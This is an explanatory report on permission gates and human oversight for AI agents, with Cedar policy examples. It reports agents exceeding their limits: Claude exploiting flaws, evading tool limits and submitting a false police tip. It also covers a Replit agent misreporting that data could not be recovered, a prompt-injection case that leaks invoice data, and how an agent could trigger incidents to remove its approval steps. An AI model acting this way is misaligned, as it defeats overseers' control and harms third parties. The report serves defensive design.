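| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, after Anthropic improved the classifier | 7% |

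The test on real actions is the closest to ordinary use, but it covers only 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of these actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls. The slower check removed most of those false alarms but let more of the dangerous actions through.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Practitioners likewise weigh whether an action fits the task when they answer a prompt.

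Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands in the experiment with testers, and the testers caught only six that it missed. Adding the human check would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point. But that comparison applies to people clicking through routine prompts. Anthropic describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found production-level harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users generally choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

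*Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic reported, particularly because auto mode does not check some file edits. Anthropic exempts edits inside the project because developers can review them later through version control. That review may come too late if an edited file controls a deployment that starts automatically.

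Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

### When asking a person works

Kaptein and colleagues make three objections to relying on human approval. A large group of agents produces more requests than people can meaningfully review. The harm may already have begun by the time the agent asks, for example if it has read data it should not have opened. An attacker can also lead an agent to the approval gate through steps that each look innocent. They still consider approval powerful when a policy requires it selectively and gives the reviewer the relevant context. In their view, the policy must specify when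 to ask for approval, what to show the reviewer and what the agent may do once approved.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) supports the objection about scale with a mathematical model, not an experiment with reviewers. In the model, if reviewers tire with each request, a system that asks for approval of everything can be less safe than one that asks less often.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests how much context helps. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, because the tool, the recipient and the file name all look right.

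They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt. Each person judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The inputs, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
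| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Rearranging those facts may have helped further, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 4. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the study were unsafe, so reviewers had more reason to stay alert than they would at work.

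Better prompts also take longer to read. At 33.2 seconds each, 4,000 requests a day would take reviewers about 37 hours, compared with 18 hours for the short description. A company that wants informed decisions therefore has to ask for approval less often.

Asking people for approval less often may not make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who were asked to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. When a model handled the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest, people blocked 53.9%.

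A third group set its own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but it blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. They approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action individually.

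Yan did not establish why. Some participants may have assumed that their rules already protected them. Those most opposed to an action could also have chosen "never", which would have left the prompts to people more willing to approve it. Yan also assigned some later participants directly to the group that wrote rules, so assignment was not fully random. The results are still evidence against the idea that fewer prompts alone lead to better decisions.

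### Validators, classifiers and trial runs

Bakal would replace many human approvals with validators, which are fast and consistent. A validator is better for checking an exact condition, such as whether a release has two recorded approvals. It can't determine what a user meant by "clean up", and a badly written validator makes the same mistake on every request.

A classifier can interpret the user's words and consider actions that no rule anticipated. One of Claude Code's default rules blocks agents from searching for credentials they can use, which is close to what the PocketOS agent did. But a classifier can judge similar cases differently, and its decisions are harder to check than a script's. Validators or a policy engine are therefore better at enforcing exact conditions such as a freeze, even if a classifier handles everything else.

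Checks on a command can miss harm that its text does not reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the build can recreate, but in another the project's instructions make it delete the source code and its history. A person who sees only the command can't tell which it will do either.

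The Caper system first runs each command in a closed copy of the project, with the network disconnected. It records which files the command changes, which protected files it reads and which connections it attempts. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent a reason.

On SABER, a benchmark of 682 tasks in which careless work causes harm, 6.7% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for six other systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. On a second benchmark, which hides the damage inside a tool the user asks the agent to run, 7.8% of runs with Caper ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for the others. Caper blocked only 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Wu, Chen and colleagues built the second benchmark themselves,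 and it suits a system that observes what commands do.

Trial runs work only for effects that stay inside the closed copy. Caper can undo a deleted file, but it could not recall an email, reverse a payment or withdraw a release that customers had already used. These last three are among the actions that most need a person's approval. A trial run in staging could still give the approver better evidence than the command alone.

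### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These include systems that screen job applicants and some that serve as safety components in regulated products. An agent that deploys an ordinary website is probably not high-risk under the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build in some of these measures and leave others to the organisation using the system.

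The article does not require a person to approve every action. Its closest requirement covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a public place. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

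These duties do not apply yet. When Kaptein and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, the duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the standalone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. For AI embedded in regulated products, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

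Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law, by focusing on providers, does too little to address design and context as causes of this bias. The experiments with approval prompts support that concern, since people approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt contained more of the relevant facts. A company could train its staff to recognise this bias and still give them hundreds of uninformative prompts a day.

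## When an incident changes what an agent may do

Waiting for approval normally does little harm, but during an outage every minute of delay prolongs the damage, so a company might let an agent act more freely. It might instead restrict the agent, because engineers understand a failing system less well than a healthy one and a mistaken change can make things worse. Microsoft sells an agent that can work with less supervision during incidents. In October 2026, Anthropic cut off its own agents' internet access in tests after finding that they had misused it.

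### Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent helps companies keep services running on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. The agent investigates a problem and can then restart a service, add capacity or take any other action available through Azure's command-line tool, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. Its permissions determine which resources it can reach, and a separate run mode setting determines whether it must ask before acting.

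Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* describes two permission levels. A Reader agent can only examine services and their logs. A Privileged agent can also change the services. If a Reader agent needs to restart something, an administrator can lend it their own permissions for that one operation.

Microsoft's *Run modes* describes two settings. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to the infrastructure and waits for an administrator to approve it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports what it did. Review mode doesn't cover emails or chat messages, so the agent could send a wrong explanation of an outage without approval unless the company adds a separate rule.

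The run mode can vary with the incident. Administrators write response plans, each with its own run mode and filters. Microsoft's *Incident response plans* lists filters for severity, affected service, incident type (such as "Major" or "Security") and words in the title. Microsoft's *Response plan* shows that the available filters depend on where the incidents come from. Azure's own monitoring offers only severity and title filters, so a plan for its incidents can identify a security incident only by its title.

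A response plan can change an agent's run mode, tools and instructions, but the agent keeps the same Azure roles. An incident can therefore remove the need for approval without giving the agent more permissions. For example, a Reader agent in Autonomous mode still has to find an administrator before it can restart a service, which may defeat the purpose of Autonomous mode if the incident happens at night.

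Microsoft's defaults conflict with its advice. It recommends Review mode for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous mode for incidents in staging and development. Yet new response plans start in Autonomous mode. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Run modes* gave the default as Review. *Incident platforms* describes a ready-made plan that handles the highest-priority alerts for every service in Autonomous mode. A company that accepts these defaults gives the agent the most freedom in its most serious incidents. Microsoft's *Incident management* suggests, as one option, sending low-priority incidents to the agent and high-priority ones to people.

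Microsoft advises companies to watch the agent in Review mode for two to four weeks, then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve its proposals. Consistent approval is weak evidence that the agent is ready. Companies may see only a few incidents of each kind in a month, and people approve nearly everything when prompts are routine, as Claude Code's 97% acceptance rate showed.

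A rough calculation gives a better guide to when an agent should ask. Suppose an outage costs c per minute and approval takes d minutes. Let q be the chance that the agent proposes a harmful action that the approver would have stopped, and h the cost of that action. Acting without approval is cheaper on average if

q × h < c × d

If an outage costs $1,000 a minute (c), the wait is ten minutes and the chance of a harmful proposal is 2% (q), skipping the wait is worthwhile only if the harm would cost less than $500,000 (h). Mistakenly restarting a web server costs far less than that, but deleting a customer database could cost far more. A more severe outage raises c, which favours speed, but it doesn't reduce the cost of deleting a database. It may also raise q, because the agent is working from incomplete evidence.

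Removing the approval step for a short list of reversible actions therefore makes more sense than removing it for an entire incident. Azure SRE Agent allows this. According to Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, a policy can name an exact command, and the run mode applies only when no more specific policy matches. A company could leave the agent in Review mode, allow it to restart one web service without approval, and forbid the most dangerous tools everywhere.

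### Emergency access for people

Organisations faced the same problem with human staff long before they had agents. Their usual solution is break-glass access, which lets someone exceed their normal permissions in an emergency and is named after fire alarms behind a glass panel. For example, a hospital doctor may need the records of an unconscious patient who is normally under another department's care. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a procedure for obtaining electronic records in an emergency. Similarly, an engineer who can normally only read production data may need to change it during an outage.

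The details vary, but companies usually name in advance who may use emergency access, such as the engineers on call. An engineer who needs it proves their identity again and records a reason, often with an incident number. The system grants access at once and alerts others, such as the security team. Some companies require a second person's approval for the most powerful accounts.

The access ends automatically after a fixed period, perhaps an hour, and the engineer must request it again to continue. If the company keeps an emergency password in a safe, someone changes it after each use. Afterwards, a person who wasn't involved compares the log of commands with the stated reason. Frequent use of emergency access suggests that the ordinary permissions are too narrow or that engineers are using it as a shortcut.

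These arrangements allow some risk of misuse because the engineer expects to answer for it later. That expectation does little to restrain an agent, which has no job to lose and may give a false account of its actions, as Lemkin found when Replit's agent wrongly told him that his data could not be recovered. An agent could reasonably ask for emergency access, but a person should decide whether to grant it.

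Azure SRE Agent can borrow an administrator's permissions until an operation ends. Microsoft's *Tool access policies* also describes a temporary override that lets an on-call engineer allow a tool within a single thread, the conversation in which the agent handles an incident. However, according to a Microsoft blog post, if the same alert fires again during the investigation, the agent adds it to the existing thread. The override would presumably cover the new alert too, so a time limit would be useful.

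### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described four kinds of misbehaviour by Claude on real websites and systems. Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access restriction and evaded limits on its own web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House.

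Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent that does this may well find any route an activation policy leaves open.

In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the task of inventing and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders, it submitted a form saying it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

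Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to not hearing about it for months. Their statement said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and that technology companies must prevent such submissions. The tip's small impact doesn't answer this criticism, because it was the spam label that kept the tip from investigators.

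Anthropic found the new cases during a review that began in July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how hard such a search can be. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did in tests, and found three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January, which researchers found only in August. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed, finding no other cases as serious as those four.

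In all four cases, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet, so the limit existed only in the instructions.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This restriction doesn't depend on Claude's judgement, because a model with no connection can't submit a form, however persistent it is. It does depend on the connection actually being off, and the four earlier cases show that Anthropic must verify this. The suspension also restricts evaluations in which nothing went wrong, and makes it harder to test how agents behave on the live web. It applies only to evaluations, although the report also covers Claude's internal use.

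Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a narrower control that was already in place, a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This would help with a misconfigured simulation, but probably not with a case like the one in Philadelphia, where using websites was part of the task.

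Сизов reported that access would stay off until Anthropic was confident it could control its agents. Anthropic does not appear to have announced since then that access has been restored. Amazon's reset had a fixed length of 90 days, whereas this suspension lasts until Anthropic judges that it is ready to end it. An open-ended suspension avoids restoring access before the problem is fixed, but software can't check whether a company is confident.

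The UK's AI Security Institute made a similar change after testing another model, Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. Internet access is no longer standard in the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

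### Undoing a deployment during an outage

A restriction meant to stop an incident from getting worse can also block the repair. Bakal's incident-response skill calls for rolling back the latest deployment, a common first step because recent changes often cause outages. But a rollback is itself a production change, so an agent can't follow the skill if its company forbids all production changes during an outage.

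In Cedar, the exception has to go into the ban itself:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action,
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"production"
) when {
  !(context.input has incident &&
    context.input.incident == "none")
} unless {
  action in [
    AgentCore::Action::"Release___get_status",
    AgentCore::Action::"Release___rollback"
  ]
};
```

The company's interceptor supplies the incident status from the tracker. Unless the status is "none", the ban blocks everything except reading a service's status and rolling back a release. A second rule has to permit the rollback:

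```
permit(
  principal == AgentCore::IamEntity::"ProdAgent",
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Release___rollback",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"production"
) when {
  context.input has incident &&
  context.input.incident == "major" &&
  context.input has incident_service &&
  context.input.service == context.input.incident_service &&
  context.input has reversible &&
  context.input.reversible
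};
```

The agent supplies only the name of the service it wants to roll back. The interceptor adds the name of the affected service from the tracker. From the deployment record, it adds a true-or-false value that shows whether the company can undo the release safely.

Suppose the agent deploys version 4.2 of the website at 11:00. Errors begin at 11:05, and at 11:12 the engineer on call declares a major incident affecting the website. Requests at 11:15 would have these results:

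| Request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return the website to version 4.1 | Allowed | The incident names the website, and the release is reversible |
| Deploy version 4.3, which contains a repair | Refused | The ban exempts rollbacks but not new releases |
| Roll back the payments service | Refused | The incident names a different service |
| Return to 4.1 after 4.2 deleted data that 4.1 needs | Refused | The deployment record marks the release as irreversible |

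Refusing version 4.3 may prolong the outage if a new release is the only repair. The engineer would then have to use emergency access to deploy that release. The restriction is still reasonable because version 4.1 has already run in production, unlike a hurried repair.

"Undo the latest deployment" is a risky instruction if the agent repeats it. If the rollback succeeds but the confirmation is lost, the agent may try again. The latest deployment is now the rollback, so undoing it would restore the faulty version. The rollback tool should therefore require the identifier of the deployment to undo, and refuse a second request to undo the same one.

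A rollback can also reopen a security hole. If version 4.2 fixed a vulnerability, returning to 4.1 exposes the website to attack again. The deployment record should mark such a release as irreversible so that a person decides whether to roll it back. If the tracker gives attacks their own status, such as "security", the second rule also blocks automatic rollbacks during an attack, when they might destroy evidence.

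### Who may declare an incident

These rules give considerable power to whoever sets the incident status. At some companies any employee can declare an incident, and the engineer on call then confirms its severity. Azure SRE Agent can start without anyone declaring an incident if an alert matches a response plan's filters. If the plan takes incidents from a ticketing system, anyone who can open a ticket with the right priority and title might be able to start an autonomous response. An attacker might also start one by overloading a service until an alert fires.

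An agent might also be able to trigger an incident. Microsoft always gives Azure SRE Agent a role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings, even at the Reader level, so that it can manage alerts from start to finish. By lowering an alert's threshold, the agent could make the alert fire, and the matching response plan might run in Autonomous mode. In Review mode, a person would probably have to approve the new threshold first. But scheduled tasks run in Autonomous mode by default, so the agent could change the threshold during one of those. The agent's permissions would stay the same, but a Privileged agent would no longer need approval for its next change.

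An agent that deploys a faulty version causes a real incident, and so may gain wider permissions without intending to. This follows from the documented permissions, but Microsoft has not reported it.

Closing an alert can matter just as much. If a ban on deployments depends on whether any alert is open, an agent that closes the last one lifts the ban. It might do this in good faith, after concluding that its repair worked.

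An agent should be able to trigger a change to its own permissions only if the change narrows them. Progent applies the same test to proposed rules. Under this rule, anyone, including an agent, can report an incident and stop deployments immediately. Widening permissions should require confirmation from a person or from a monitoring system that the agent can't alter. Only a person or such a system should be able to lift the restrictions afterwards.

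The tracker would then need separate fields for reported and confirmed incidents. In the website example, the ban would depend on the first field and the rollback rule on the second. However, a false report would stop every release until someone dismissed it. An attacker could file one to delay a security fix, so people need a quick way to reject false reports.

### When the status is unknown

Sometimes the tracker is down and nobody can tell whether an incident is in progress. The cautious response is to allow only actions that would be permitted either way. If P stands for the set of permitted actions, then

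P(unknown) = P(no incident) ∩ P(incident)

In the website example, the agent may deploy when there is no incident and roll back during a major one. Reading the status is the only action allowed in both cases. When the status is missing, the two Cedar rules already allow only that action, because the ban on deploying applies and the rollback rule is not satisfied.

In Azure SRE Agent, a main agent can hand work to child agents, which have no way to ask a person for approval. If a rule requires approval before a child runs a command, the software blocks the command, according to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*. If the rule requires approval only afterwards, the command has already run, so the software can only withhold the output from the child.

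An outage that takes down the tracker also stops the agent from rolling back, so people's emergency access must not depend on the tracker.

If the company reuses the last known status in the meantime, it should do so only to apply restrictions. Otherwise an outdated "major" status would keep the rollback permission active after the incident had ended.

Permissions widened during an incident should also expire on their own, because people forget to close incidents. An hour is long enough to roll back most releases, and the engineer on call can renew the permissions if the outage continues.
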